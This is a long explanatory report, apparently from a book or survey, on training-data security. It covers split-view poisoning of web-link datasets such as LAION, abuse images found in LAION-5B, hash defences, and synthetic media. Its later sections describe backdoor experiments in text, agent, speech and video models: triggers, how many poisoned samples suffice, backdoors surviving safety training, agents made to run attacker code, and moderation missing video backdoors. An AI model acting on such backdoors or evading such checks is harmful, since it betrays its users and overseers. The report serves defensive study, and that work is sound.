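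Storing each client's material separately, with different keys, stops one stolen login from opening everything. Mercor's customers who kept the work on their own platforms had a strong form of this separation. That doesn't protect the experts, whose interviews and documents Mercor holds. RAND's security levels don't help the experts either, because those levels apply to the protection of model weights.

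The most dependable protection for recordings is not to have them. A supplier could keep an interview's score and transcript and discard the video, or have a specialist firm check a passport and report only whether it is valid. Where it does need the recording, the time it keeps it determines how much a thief can take. If a company records $\lambda$ interviews a day and deletes each one after $T$ days, an intruder finds

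$$N = \lambda T$$

of them. At 1,000 interviews a day, deletion after 30 days leaves 30,000 recordings to steal, while a company that keeps everything for three years has more than a million. Early deletion makes it harder to investigate cheating or answer a complaint from a rejected applicant, but a few months would probably be enough for both.

Deletion has to come before any training on the recordings, though, because deleting an interview afterward does not remove what a model learned from it.

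After the breach, Mercor audited the outside software it uses, began replacing credentials regularly, tightened its network and cloud rules, hired independent testers and set up round-the-clock monitoring. These are sensible responses to how the intruder got in, but none of the measures it has announced would reduce the number of faces and voices it keeps.

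## Image, audio and video datasets collected from web links

Mercor's customers buy data that experts write on request. Media datasets for pretraining are much larger, and many are lists of web links with captions, so each developer downloads its own copy of the files.

LAION, a non-profit organisation, publishes the best-known lists of this kind. The largest, LAION-5B, had more than 5.85 billion entries, according to LAION (2023). The makers of Stable Diffusion, the image generator that NovelAI adapted, trained it on parts of that list. According to LAION's *Questions, answered*, the organisation downloaded each picture, used a model to score how well the picture matched the text attached to it on the web page, and then discarded the picture. Developers usually fetch the pictures with a free program called img2dataset.

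LAION publishes links instead of the pictures because the pictures would fill several hundred terabytes and distributing copies raises copyright and privacy problems. But a developer who visits a link a year later receives whatever the owner of the address serves that day, which may no longer be the file LAION found. In *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) showed how cheaply an attacker could exploit this difference, using a method they call split-view poisoning.

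### Buying control of a dataset

Every web address contains a domain name, such as example.com, which its owner rents for a limited time. If the owner stops paying, anyone can rent the name and put new files at the old addresses. An attacker who does this does not need to know when developers will download the dataset, because every later download gets the new files. The attacker cannot change the captions, which are in the published list, but can read them first and rent the domains of files whose captions suit the plan.

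To find out how much of each dataset was on domains that were for sale, Carlini and colleagues looked up every domain in May 2022 and again that August, each time from two data centres. They counted a domain as expired if all four lookups failed. They then checked which expired domains a registrar was offering, left out those that speculators already held, and ranked the rest by images per dollar. The last two columns below are minimums.

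| Dataset | Images | Released | On expired domains | Controllable for $1,000 | Downloads a month |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FaceScrub | 100,000 | 2014 | 4.51% | 0.61% | 7 |
| CC-3M | 3.3 million | 2018 | 1.04% | 0.08% | 29 |
| LAION-400M | 408 million | 2021 | 0.71% | 0.05% | 10 |
| COYO-700M | 747 million | 2022 | 1.51% | 0.10% | 5 |
| LAION-2B-en (English part of LAION-5B) | 2.3 billion | 2022 | 0.29% | 0.01% | 7 |

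Carlini and colleagues give slightly higher shares in their text than in their table, up to 0.79 percent, but in both cases these tiny percentages represent large numbers of pictures. Control of 0.01 percent of LAION-400M, about 40,000 pictures, cost less than $60 a year at 2023 prices. When they simulated an attack on that dataset, replacing 1,000 pictures was often enough to plant a chosen error.

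Older lists have generally lost more of their domains, but new lists are vulnerable too. On the day COYO-700M came out, an attacker with $1,000 could already have controlled 0.1 percent of it, because its makers had spent nearly a year collecting the links and some of the earliest domains had expired by then.

An attack on an old list matters only if people still download from it. Carlini and colleagues rented six domains from each dataset and logged the requests, answering each with "not found" so that they poisoned nothing. They received about 15 million requests a month, many from ordinary web crawlers. They counted a visitor as downloading a dataset only if it requested at least 90 percent of that dataset's pictures on their domains, and if those pictures made up at least half of its requests. By this test, they found more than 800 downloads that they could have poisoned, over a period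 the paper gives as twelve months in one place and six in another. The true number is probably higher, since a developer who split the work among several machines would not have met the test. People usually downloaded smaller selections from the billion-image lists instead of the whole lists.

The team then looked for domains that had changed both their owner and their pictures, a sign that somebody had already done this. They had the original pictures for CC-3M, and among domains with more than ten images they found one match. A speculator had bought it and was serving an advertisement in place of every picture. The change wasn't intended as poisoning, but developers who downloaded the dataset would have trained on the advertisement under the old captions.

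For LAION-400M, the team had only a numerical summary of each original picture. By August 2022, some 183 million pictures no longer closely matched their summaries. The team examined a few thousand of the 4.2 million domains involved, including the 700 with the most changes, and found nothing malicious. This is good evidence that nobody had carried out a large, crude attack by then, but much weaker evidence against a careful one, because an attacker could have spread 1,000 pictures over small domains that the sample missed.

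### Child abuse images in LAION-5B

In September 2023 another researcher warned David Thiel, chief technologist of the Stanford Internet Observatory, that a public dataset might contain images of child sexual abuse. The warning was based on keywords in the image descriptions (Fortune, 2023). In *Identifying and Eliminating CSAM in Generative ML Training Data and Models*, Thiel (2023) checked LAION-5B against the fingerprints that child-protection organisations keep of known abuse images. One tool was Microsoft's PhotoDNA, which also matches slightly altered copies. Thiel then searched for images similar to the matches and used classifiers to find more candidates.

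Stanford Internet Observatory's *Investigation Finds AI Image Generation Models Trained on Child Abuse* explains that the researchers did not view the images. The Canadian Centre for Child Protection confirmed matches where possible. The Register's *Study uncovers presence of CSAM in popular AI training dataset* (2023) reports that the team examined more than 32 million entries and validated 1,008 images, a count they thought was probably "a significant undercount". The images came from mainstream social media as well as adult sites.

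Thiel told 404 Media that anyone who had downloaded the full dataset possessed such images unless they had taken extraordinary measures to avoid it. Because LAION distributed only links, the images were on its users' disks rather than its own.

LAION withdrew the dataset on December 19, 2023. LAION (2024) complains that it heard of the findings from Bloomberg a day before Stanford published them, although Stanford had known for weeks or months. The complaint has some merit, because security researchers normally warn the maintainer first, and publicity about a list of illegal links can help people who want to find them. But 404 Media reports that public chats on LAION's Discord server show its leaders already knew such material might be in their datasets.

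Withdrawing the list did not remove existing copies of it or the pictures people had already downloaded. LAION asked users to delete the dataset or clean it themselves, but could not check whether they did. Models already trained on the data also stayed in use.

LAION released the cleaned version, Re-LAION-5B, on August 30, 2024. In early 2023, in response to Carlini and colleagues' work, it had computed fingerprints for the original images to stop poisoning. The fingerprints also let it search for abuse images without opening any pictures or links. The Internet Watch Foundation and the Canadian Centre supplied 16.2 million fingerprints of known abuse material, and Thiel supplied 3,114.

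LAION found 1,129 matches with the Canadian list, 18 with the Internet Watch Foundation's and 1,714 with Thiel's. These add up to 2,861, but LAION reports a total of 2,236, presumably because the lists overlap. It removed all 2,236 links, including Thiel's 1,008. LAION calls the total an upper bound, since many of the links are probably dead, and says it refutes claims that there were many thousands. But it is an upper bound only for images that were on one of the lists and whose files matched exactly. The search could miss resized copies and images that no organisation had catalogued.

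LAION also used an automatic score of how likely each picture was to be sexually explicit. One version of Re-LAION-5B leaves out about 65 million entries that scored above 0.95 and had suspicious keywords. A stricter version uses a threshold of 0.45 and leaves out 176 million. LAION gives the new total as 5,526,641,167 pairs, about 320 million fewer than the 2023 count, so these removals explain only part of the fall. Because millions of entries were removed, a developer can compare the old and new lists and delete everything that has disappeared without learning which of the missing links led to abuse images.

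ABC News' *Child abuse images removed from AI image-generator training source, researchers say* lists Midjourney as well as Stable Diffusion among the generators that drew on LAION's index. LAION strongly advises against using even the cleaned lists for commercial products. Stanford scanned only LAION's dataset for its report, so the finding is little evidence of how common such images are in other datasets. Outsiders could check LAION's list only because LAION had published it.

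### Fingerprints, copies and checks on sources

The fingerprint that protects against a replaced picture is the same kind of hash that a maker uses to sign a model file. The publisher of a list computes $h_i = H(x_i)$ for each picture, and the download program keeps a file only if

$$H(x_i') = h_i$$

Carlini and colleagues added this check to img2dataset as an option and reported that the maintainers of six datasets had begun publishing fingerprints. Three large datasets that appeared after the first version of their paper still had none. Publishing fingerprints also does not ensure that download tools use them. Two older face datasets came with fingerprints, but only one of the six most popular download scripts for each dataset checked them.

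The check discards many usable images because websites often change their pictures for harmless reasons. A site may shrink its images during a redesign, or compress them again so that pages load faster. The picture looks the same, but the bytes in the file differ, and so does the hash. Of the 3.3 million images in CC-3M, 2.9 million were still online in 2023, but only 1.1 million had their original hash. A developer who insisted on exact matches would have thrown away 62 percent of the available pictures to stop an attacker who could control perhaps 0.08 percent for $1,000.

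Perceptual fingerprints, such as PhotoDNA's, tolerate small changes, so checking with them would keep most of these pictures. They are suited to finding known abuse images, because many copies have only been resized. They protect poorly against poisoning, because an attacker can make faint changes to a new picture until its fingerprint matches the old picture's.

The publisher also has to compute the fingerprints early. LAION assembled its list from web data up to September 2022 but computed the fingerprints in early 2023. If somebody replaced a picture in between, the replacement would have received a valid fingerprint and passed every later check. LAION had already downloaded each original to score how well it matched its caption, and could have recorded the fingerprint then with almost no extra work.

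A developer can also keep its own copies, so that it can check the files once and train on them repeatedly. Cloud storage typically costs about 2 cents per gigabyte a month, so 300 terabytes would cost about $6,000 a month, a small amount compared with the cost of training a large model. A public archive is harder, because its owner would be distributing other people's photographs, some of which might be illegal to possess.

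Keeping a copy of a file does not help if the file was already bad when it was copied. Carlini and colleagues showed this with Wikipedia, which publishes a snapshot of all its articles twice a month and copies them in a predictable order. An attacker can vandalise an article shortly before its turn, and the snapshot preserves the change even if an editor reverses it minutes later. They estimated that such edits could get into 6.5 percent of English articles, although bans and limits on editing would prevent an attack on that scale. Delaying each snapshot while editors review it would help, because half of the reversals they studied came within five minutes and about 90 percent within a day.

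Government agencies have since adopted much of this advice. In May 2025 the US National Security Agency (NSA), with other agencies in the United States, Australia, New Zealand and the United Kingdom, published *AI Data Security*, which includes guidance on training data. It advises publishers of web lists to attach a hash to every file and to download the files again periodically to check for changes. Developers should discard any file that fails the check. The guidance also recommends keeping a signed log of where each file came from and who changed it. Staff should be able to add entries to the log but not alter old ones. If they crop a picture, for example, they should store the result as a new entry. Keeping such a log takes little work for a company that has just started collecting data, but a lot for one that has already mixed several old datasets together.

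The agencies offer much less help with raw web crawls, since there is no original version to compare them with. They suggest trusting a picture and its caption only if the pair appears on many different websites, which would force an attacker to control many sites. That rule favours stock photographs and celebrities over a village festival that one person photographed, so it could easily narrow what a model learns about the world. The agencies advise organisations that can't check such data properly not to use it, and describe filtering at web scale as "a best-effort endeavor". The Israeli research institute INSS similarly judged in July 2026 that detection of and defence against poisoning remain weak.

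### Lists of speech and video clips

Carlini and colleagues measured only image datasets. They mention VGGSound, a dataset of clips with sound, as another that is distributed as links, but did not count its expired domains or downloads. Applying their results to speech and video is therefore an inference, and how far they apply depends on where the clips are hosted.

Podcasts, local radio programmes and recordings on personal websites sit on domains that can expire, as the images in LAION's lists do. An attacker who bought an expired domain could replace an audio file as easily as a picture. The share of domains for sale is probably similar, but each may be more useful to an attacker, since one abandoned podcast site can hold hundreds of hours of a single voice.

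Most video links lead to a few large platforms, where this attack hardly works. YouTube will not let its domain expire, and an uploader cannot replace a finished video with a different one at the same address. An attacker would have to upload new clips and hope that a developer collects them. The more common problem is that clips disappear when users delete them or close their accounts.

The fingerprint defence also works less well for video. Platforms compress each upload into several versions and may send different ones to different visitors, so two downloads of the same clip can easily have different hashes even if nobody has tampered with it. A developer could compare samples of the picture and sound instead, but this has the same weakness as perceptual fingerprints.

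The risk also depends on when captions are written. An attacker who replaces images linked from LAION's lists has to use the existing captions. In video training, another model usually writes the caption after the download, so a replaced clip gets a description that fits it. This defeats attacks that rely on a mismatch, such as pictures of dogs with captions about cats, unless the attacker can also fool the captioning model. It does not protect against clips that are accurately described but show their subject in a slanted way.

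For people whose faces and voices are in the data, links have one advantage over copies. If someone deletes a video, it disappears from every later download of the list, but a developer's private archive keeps it. Keeping an archive, the best defence against poisoning, therefore weakens the only control that many speakers have. An archive could respect deletions by periodically checking whether each link still works, but it would also lose clips whose owners had let a website lapse.

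### Generated media in the data

Replaced files are still rare as far as anyone knows, but AI-generated files are common. Deezer, a French music streaming service, has run a detector for AI-generated music on its uploads since January 2025. Wendel (2026, *AI music toggle lets users filter content*) reports that Deezer was receiving nearly 90,000 fully AI-generated tracks a day in October 2026, more than half of all deliveries on peak days. A year earlier the figure was about 50,000, according to Reuters (*Deezer to launch AI music filter as survey finds user demand*). Deezer had detected more than 42 million such tracks by August 2026.

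AI-generated tracks make up only 1 to 3 percent of streams on Deezer, partly because the service keeps them out of its recommendations. Deezer found that up to 85 percent of those streams were fraudulent in 2025, meaning that somebody manipulated the play counts to collect royalties. A developer who sampled evenly from a peak day's uploads would get a dataset that was about half synthetic, compared with at most 3 percent if the sample were weighted by listening. These figures cover music on one service, and the share among podcasts or video clips could be quite different.

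Deezer's *AI music has surpassed 50% of new music uploads* (2026) explains that the detector looks for traces, usually inaudible, that each generator leaves in the sound. The company puts its misses at about 2 in 1,000 generated tracks and its false alarms at under 1 in 10,000 human ones. If a share $s$ of a collection is synthetic and the detector misses a share $m$ of that, the synthetic share after filtering is roughly

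$$\frac{s\,m}{s\,m + (1-s)}$$

If half of a music collection is synthetic and Deezer's detector filters it at the company's stated miss rate, 0.2 percent of the remaining tracks are synthetic. If a new generator leaves unfamiliar traces and the detector misses 20 percent of the synthetic tracks, that share is about 17 percent. Deezer says it can usually add a generator once it has examples, and that it has made progress on detecting music from unknown generators. However, it sells the detector and has not given a separate error rate for unknown generators. Tracks that people made with some help from AI are harder to detect.

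Researchers worry about this material because of model collapse, the decline of models that train on the output of earlier models. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) traces it to errors that build up from one generation to the next. Each generation learns from a limited sample, cannot represent the data perfectly, and does not train perfectly either. The effect of sampling is easy to calculate. If a share $p$ of recordings have a certain accent, the chance that $n$ random recordings include none of them is

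$$(1-p)^n$$

If 1 percent of recordings contain a particular accent, a random sample of 100 has a 37 percent chance of missing it. A model trained only on a sample without the accent would have no examples of it, and neither would any model trained on its output. Real training sets are far larger, so rare voices would not disappear this quickly by chance, but generators that favour typical output could gradually remove them.

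Estimates of the danger differ widely. *Context Collapse* (2026) describes a theoretical result that as little as 0.1 percent synthetic data can stop a model from improving as its training set grows. Deezer's 0.2 percent is above that level. The survey also notes that many catastrophic scenarios rely on unrealistic training conditions. *Position* (2025) found eight definitions of model collapse in 28 publications, and argues that developers can avoid the most widely feared outcomes with practices they already follow.

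Much of this disagreement depends on whether models keep getting new human data. Collapse typically appears within a few generations when each new model gets too little of it, and experiments that replace all the real data with synthetic data are the harshest case. Companies do not train that way. They usually add new data to what they already have, and they select the synthetic data they make themselves, though nobody filters the generated clips that enter a scrape unnoticed. Clark and colleagues, for example, trained their voice model on its own readings only after software had separated the good ones from the failures.

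*Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* cites observations from regression (fitting curves to numbers), text and images. Speech and video generators also learn from samples, so the same errors should build up in them, but developers cannot tell how fast from the image results. Video might also have its own problems, for instance if small mistakes in how objects move become more common with each generation of models.

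Developers can also avoid the detector by using older recordings. LAION-5B's links date from September 2022 or earlier, before generated pictures were common online, which makes the list more useful for this purpose than a new one. But more of a list's domains expire as it ages, and an attacker or advertiser can then put a newly generated picture at a 2021 address. Only a copy or fingerprint made at the time shows that a file is as old as its link.

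## Poisoning experiments on text, speech and video models

Carlini and colleagues showed that an attacker can control a small part of a web dataset for very little money. The damage depends on how many poisoned examples it takes to change a model's behaviour. Researchers have measured this for text, speech and video models, but they attacked different stages of training and counted success differently.

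### 250 documents in a text model

Earlier experiments on pretraining assumed that an attacker controls a fixed percentage of the data, such as 0.1 percent. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) asked whether the number of poisoned documents matters more. Their attacker can add a limited number of documents to the training data, and aims to make the model produce gibberish after a trigger phrase but behave normally otherwise. This is more a nuisance than a danger, but researchers can measure it during pretraining, whereas they can measure a backdoor that unlocks answers to harmful requests only after the developer has trained the model to refuse them.

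Souly and colleagues trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion weights. The main runs used about 20 tokens of text per weight, a common rule for using computing power efficiently, so the smallest models were trained on 12 billion tokens and the largest on 260 billion. The team scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random through this text and ran each combination three times.

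They then compared what each model wrote with and without the trigger, using perplexity, a measure of how unpredictable a text is. If a model gives the tokens of a text the probabilities $p_1, \dots, p_n$, then

$$\text{perplexity} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ln p_i\right)$$

A perplexity of 10 means the model was, on average, about as unsure as if it were choosing among ten equally likely tokens. The team treated a rise in perplexity of more than 50 as a successful attack. With 250 poisoned documents, the rise exceeded 200 at every model size by the end of training. With 100 documents, the attack failed.

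The poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens, so 250 of them contain 420,000 tokens. For the largest model, the poisoned share of the training text was

$$\frac{420{,}000}{260{,}000{,}000{,}000} \approx 0.00016\%$$

Poisoned text made up 0.0035 percent of the smallest model's training data. The largest model was trained on more than 20 times as much clean text, but it learned the backdoor about equally well and at a similar point in training.

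This changes the risk for large models in particular. If an attack needs a share $s$ of a training set of $D$ tokens, and each document has $\ell$ tokens, the attacker has to place

$$N = \frac{s\,D}{\ell}$$

documents. At 0.1 percent, that is about 7,000 documents for the smallest model and 155,000 for the largest. For a pretraining mix of 6 trillion tokens, like that of Olmo 3, it is 3.6 million. On this view, sheer volume protects the biggest models. If 250 documents are enough at any size, that protection disappears, and a developer who collects more pages only gives the attacker more places to put them. The experiments stop at 13 billion weights, though, so applying the result to much larger models is an extrapolation.

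An attacker also has to plant far more than 250 documents to get 250 into a training set, because crawlers and filters drop most pages. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026) estimates that a comment planted on a web page has about a 0.13 percent chance of reaching a finished dataset. At that rate, an attacker would need to post on roughly 190,000 pages. Automated commenting software can do this, but website owners would have many chances to notice.

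Souly and colleagues found the same pattern with a different behaviour. They resumed the pretraining of Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion weights, from its halfway point and trained it to switch from English to German after a trigger. Across poisoning rates from 0.1 to 5 percent, the attack success rate (the share of triggered inputs that produce the planted behaviour) depended on how many poisoned examples the model had been trained on and hardly at all on the poisoning rate.

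They then planted the same German backdoor in GPT-3.5 Turbo through OpenAI's public fine-tuning service, using 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 questions and answers. In all three cases, success passed 80 percent with between 50 and 90 poisoned examples. The formula they fitted to these runs is

$$\text{success rate} \approx \left(\frac{2}{n}\right)^{0.9^{\beta}}$$

where $n$ is the size of the dataset and $\beta$ the number of poisoned examples. With no poison, the exponent is 1 and the success rate is close to zero. Each poisoned example shrinks the exponent, which pushes the rate towards 1. According to the formula, 80 percent success takes about 32 poisoned examples in a set of 1,000 and 37 in a set of 100,000. Both counts are lower than in the actual experiments, probably because the published coefficients are rounded, but the gap of five shows how little the size of the dataset matters.

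### What clean training removes from a text model

Developers usually train a model further on clean data even when they don't suspect a backdoor, and this may weaken it. When Souly and colleagues continued Pythia's pretraining without poison, the backdoor's success rate fell roughly with the logarithm of the number of steps, so each doubling of clean training lowered it by about the same amount. The speed of the decline varied with how they had mixed in the poison, but they tried only three mixtures and drew no conclusion about why.

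Clean training also helped the attacker by making it less likely that somebody would discover the backdoor by accident. The freshly poisoned model sometimes reacted to phrases that resembled the trigger, but further clean pretraining quickly removed most of these mistaken reactions.

Fine-tuning on corrective examples worked much faster. As a stand-in for safety training, the team trained the poisoned models on German questions with English answers. About 100 such examples cut the backdoor's success rate to below 30 percent in GPT-3.5 Turbo, and 2,000 cut it to close to zero in Pythia. But these examples corrected exactly the behaviour the team had planted. Ordinary safety training would do the same only if it already covered the behaviour the backdoor triggers, such as answering harmful requests.

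*Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (2026) describes a backdoor of that kind. Poisoning 90 of the 4,500 refusal examples (2 percent) made models comply with harmful requests more than 90 percent of the time when the trigger was present. Preference tuning for harmlessness on clean data then deactivated the backdoor.

A backdoor outside the scope of safety training can last much longer. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) trained agents that carry out tasks by typing commands on a computer. They poisoned only the pretraining data and kept all the later training stages clean. The planted behaviour was to download and run a program from the attacker's address. One trigger was any file path containing a particular company's name, so a user at that company could set it off with a routine request.

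With 0.1 percent of its pretraining text poisoned, the agent with 4 billion weights ran the attacker's command at least once in 32 attempts on 92.7 percent of triggered requests. The figure was 51.9 percent for the model with 1.7 billion weights and 13.1 percent for the one with 600 million. When the trigger was a rare string of symbols, the largest model reached only 10.5 percent. Without a trigger, the poisoned models almost never produced the command, and they did about as well as clean models on ordinary tests.

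These rates measure the chance of at least one success in 32 attempts, so they are higher than the risk from a single request. If each attempt succeeds with probability $p$, the chance of at least one success is $1-(1-p)^{32}$, and 92.7 percent corresponds to a $p$ of about 8 percent. The average per attempt could be higher if some requests are much more vulnerable than others. The measure is still reasonable for an agent that many people use all day.

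The later training stages hardly affected this backdoor. Its success rate in the largest model was 92.0 percent after fine-tuning, 91.3 percent after preference tuning and 92.7 percent after reinforcement learning. The rate was low right after pretraining, when the model had not yet learned the conversation format, so a developer who tested only the pretrained model could have missed the backdoor.

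Hu and colleagues poisoned 0.1 percent of a training set of 100 billion tokens. That is 100 million tokens, about 240 times as much as the 250 documents Souly's team used. The success rate stayed above zero at 0.0005 percent, or 500,000 tokens, which is close to the amount in the gibberish experiment. A rate above zero is far from a reliable attack, but it suggests that making a model act on a trigger may not take vastly more poison than making it produce gibberish.

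*Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training* (2026) reports results between these extremes. Clean fine-tuning reduced a backdoor's success rate from 100 percent to 40 percent in a 7-billion-weight model and to 49 percent in a 3-billion-weight model. After further training with reinforcement learning, the rates were 44 and 55 percent. A backdoor designed to persist still had success rates of 81 and 74 percent after the same training. Routine clean training is therefore useful but does not guarantee that a backdoor is gone.

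### Which part of a speech model carries the backdoor

The model that Fortier and colleagues attacked with a typewriter click has three parts. An audio encoder turns a recording into numbers, a connector reshapes those numbers, and a language model with 1.1 billion weights uses them to write an answer. Developers usually take the encoder and the language model ready-made, so an attacker might corrupt the recordings used to fit the parts together or publish a poisoned part.

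The team first poisoned the recordings. They attacked one task at a time, and the model still had to do the others properly. The last two columns give the success rates with two ready-made encoders, WavLM (the team's default) and wav2vec 2.0.

| Task | Share of recordings poisoned | Planted answer | Success with WavLM | Success with wav2vec 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transcription | 5% | A fixed sentence | 99.2% | 93.9% |
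| Emotion | 7.5% | Angry | 93.7% | 74.1% |
| Gender | 7.5% | Female | 94.4% | 75.4% |
| Age | 7.5% | 25 | 94.2% | 51.8% |

The backdoor barely changed performance on ordinary recordings. The backdoored model with WavLM mis-transcribed 2.1 percent of words, against 2.5 percent for a clean one, and was slightly more accurate on emotion. One click was enough to trigger the backdoor for emotion, gender and age, but for transcription the click had to recur throughout the recording, because an early sound has little influence on words spoken much later.

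Fortier and colleagues then worked out which of the model's three parts mattered, using transcription and emotion tasks. In each test they kept one part clean, poisoned only one part, or took one part from a fully backdoored model and retrained the other two on clean data. Each cell gives the success rate for transcription, then for emotion.

| Part | Only this part stayed clean | Only this part learned from poisoned data | This part came from a backdoored model, the others retrained clean |
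|---|---|---|---|
| Audio encoder | 91.0% / 91.0% | 95.9% / 90.1% | 0% / 63.5% |
| Connector | 98.7% / 96.3% | 59.0% / 85.3% | 0% / 19.1% |
| Language model | 97.2% / 84.0% | 0% / 57.1% | 0% / 17.2% |

The encoder alone could carry either backdoor, so keeping the other parts clean did not protect the system. This makes sense because all the model's information about a recording passes through the encoder. The language model alone could not learn the transcription backdoor.

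The last column is more encouraging for people who build systems from components trained by others. Retraining the rest of the system on clean data completely removed the transcription backdoor, whichever component carried it. It also removed the gender and age backdoors, which were tested in the encoder. For emotion, backdoors in the connector and language model had success rates of 19.1 and 17.2 percent after retraining, close to the one in six expected from random guessing among six emotions. Only the emotion backdoor in the encoder survived, with a success rate of 63.5 percent.

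Fortier and colleagues suggest that clean data erases a backdoor when the planted answer plainly contradicts the recording, as a false transcript does. Clean data would be less effective against a planted emotion label, because a voice can plausibly sound both afraid and angry. This hypothesis is based on four tasks, but it implies that backdoors may last longest in judgements on which people also disagree.

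They also tested a defence that looks for poisoned examples in the training data by grouping the model's internal responses to all examples with the same label. The idea is that the poisoned examples will form their own group. With two groups, the method failed on all four tasks, and the recordings mostly split by the speaker's gender instead. With four groups, the poisoned examples did collect in one group, but the team found that number by trial and error. A defender would not know how many groups to use or which to delete.

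Results for other speech models vary widely. Xin, Lyu and Ma (2023), in *Natural Backdoor Attacks on Speech Recognition Models*, used rain, whistles and birdsong as triggers in small models that recognise single words. Poisoning 5 percent of the examples gave success rates of 96 percent or more. Everyday sounds like these can set off the backdoor without the attacker being present. Huang, Xie and Zhang (2026), in *Backdoor Attacks on Speech Emotion Recognition via TTS-Generated Poisoning*, used a snippet of synthetic speech as the trigger, and success ranged from 38 to 100 percent across four datasets and four models. They describe their poisoning ratios as low, but they got these results by poisoning 60 percent of the recordings, which would require an attacker to control most of the dataset.

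All of these models listen to speech and do not produce it, so they are only indirect evidence about voice cloning.

### Content hidden in the movement of a video

BadVideo, an attack by Wang and colleagues, exploits the details that a prompt leaves unspecified. If a user asks for a man loading strawberries into a car, the generator has to invent the billboard behind the car, the weather, and how both change during the clip. Image generators also fill in unspecified details, but anything an attacker adds to a still image is visible at once to a viewer or a filter. In a video, the attacker can also use the order of events and spread content over several seconds, so that it need not appear in any single frame.

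The team built three versions. One split an offensive word between earlier and later frames, another gradually turned a political billboard in the background into an insult, and the third slowly made the mood of a scene more disturbing. In each case the video still showed roughly what the user had asked for. The hidden content could equally be a stereotype.

Wang and colleagues imagine a victim who downloads a video generator and pays an outside company, the attacker, to fine-tune it. The victim checks the quality of the fine-tuned model on ordinary prompts and, if it looks good, puts the model to use. To test this attack, they fine-tuned two open generators, LaVie and Open-Sora, on 1,000 captioned clips, 200 of which they had poisoned.

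The table compares the backdoored models with versions fine-tuned only on clean clips. Fréchet Video Distance (FVD) measures how much generated clips differ statistically from real ones, so lower is better. The team calculated it on prompts without the trigger. The team also used an AI model to check whether clips still contained what the prompt asked for, and volunteers judged whether the planted content appeared.

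| Generator | Fine-tuning | FVD on ordinary prompts | Clips that kept the requested content | Planted content seen by volunteers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LaVie | Clean | 327 | 78.5% | 0% |
| LaVie | Poisoned | 320 to 353 | 72.8% to 76.4% | 90.2% to 92.3% |
| Open-Sora | Clean | 311 | 89.6% | 0% |
| Open-Sora | Poisoned | 312 to 358 | 71.0% to 74.9% | 79.5% to 93.5% |

A quality check on ordinary prompts would probably not reveal that these models were poisoned. Two of the three poisoned versions of Open-Sora scored slightly worse than the original downloaded model (342), but a customer could easily attribute the drop to fine-tuning. When the trigger was present, however, Open-Sora failed to show what the user had asked for in more than a quarter of clips, compared with about a tenth after clean fine-tuning, so some users would notice a problem, even if they couldn't identify it.

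Simple defences did not work. Wang and colleagues fine-tuned the backdoored models again on a set of clean clips a tenth the size of the original, and the attack still succeeded more than 80 percent of the time. Scrambling parts of the prompt disabled the backdoor only when the changes were large enough to destroy the user's request as well.

Detectors did little better. Moderation systems usually examine separate frames, and Sora's checked one frame per second, according to the team. Two safety-screening models, one from OpenAI and one from Meta, caught none of the backdoored videos. GPT-4o, a general model, caught 12 percent, and 52 percent when its instructions warned that harmful content might unfold over time. That check used 16 frames and took nearly 13 seconds per video, while a check of a single frame caught 2 percent. An AI judge that was told which planted content to look for found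 it in 80 to 96 percent of clips, so much of the difficulty may come from not being told what to look for.

The team also asked AI models to flag anything in a video that the prompt hadn't mentioned. This caught 18 percent of the backdoored videos and wrongly flagged 22 percent of the clean ones, which is worse than random guessing. Every generated video contains details the prompt didn't mention, so their presence isn't a reliable sign of a backdoor.

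The attack is also cheap. Wang and colleagues put the computing cost of making the 200 poisoned clips at $6.33, excluding the fine-tuning, which the victim pays for in their scenario.

#### Interactive video

Some newer video generators let a user steer the scene while it is being made, for instance by moving a camera through it. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *BadAction*, planted a backdoor that is triggered by a short sequence of ordinary camera movements. In 91.0 percent of their tests, the picture then froze and stopped responding to commands. Two existing detectors caught 50 and 18 percent of the triggered cases at a setting that allows 5 percent false alarms. *BadAction* describes the model's normal quality as preserved, but its FVD on ordinary inputs worsened from 345.7 to 759.1. A customer who compared the model with the original might well reject it, so the attack is weaker in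 practice than its success rate suggests.

### Why the counts do not compare

The experiments do not show that a video model needs 200 bad examples and a text model 250. They also do not show that text models are thousands of times easier to poison, even though the percentages for text are much smaller.

| | Text | Speech | Video |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source | Souly and colleagues | Fortier and colleagues | Wang and colleagues |
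| Model | Trained from scratch | Ready-made parts, partly retrained | Existing generators, fine-tuned |
| What the attacker controls | Some pretraining documents | Some labelled recordings | The clips and the fine-tuning |
| Poison | 250 documents, 0.00016% to 0.0035% of tokens | 5% or 7.5% of recordings | 200 clips, 20% of the set |
| Measure of success | Rise in perplexity | Share of triggered recordings with the planted answer | Share of triggered clips with the planted content |

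The text models were trained from scratch, with the poisoned documents mixed in among billions of other tokens. The video generators were already trained, and fine-tuning repeated the same 1,000 clips 200 times, so each model processed poisoned clips 40,000 times. Counting distinct poisoned examples doesn't capture this difference.

The percentages are also the researchers' choices, not minimums. Wang and colleagues tried rates from 5 to 30 percent and settled on 20, but always in a set of 1,000 clips. None of these speech and video studies kept the number of poisoned examples fixed while enlarging the clean set, which is how the text experiments found that a constant number suffices. If that also holds for video, 200 clips might work in a collection of a million, but if the share matters, the attacker would need 200,000.

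The closest match for the video case is the fine-tuning of GPT-3.5 Turbo, where 50 to 90 poisoned examples out of as many as 100,000 were enough to plant a behaviour. It is still a poor match, because that behaviour was a change of language, which is simple and always the same, while BadVideo has to blend a hidden message into thousands of different scenes.

Fendley, Staley and colleagues (2025), in *A Systematic Review of Poisoning Attacks Against Large Language Models*, warn that the efficiency of data poisoning and model poisoning may not be directly comparable. Souly's attacker only supplies documents. Wang's attacker changes only the data but also runs the training, and can continue until the backdoor works. Wu and colleagues also gave poisoned examples extra weight in the training objective. A developer who does its own fine-tuning rules out attackers who run the training, but is still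 exposed to poisoned clips from the web.

### When clean data strengthens a poison

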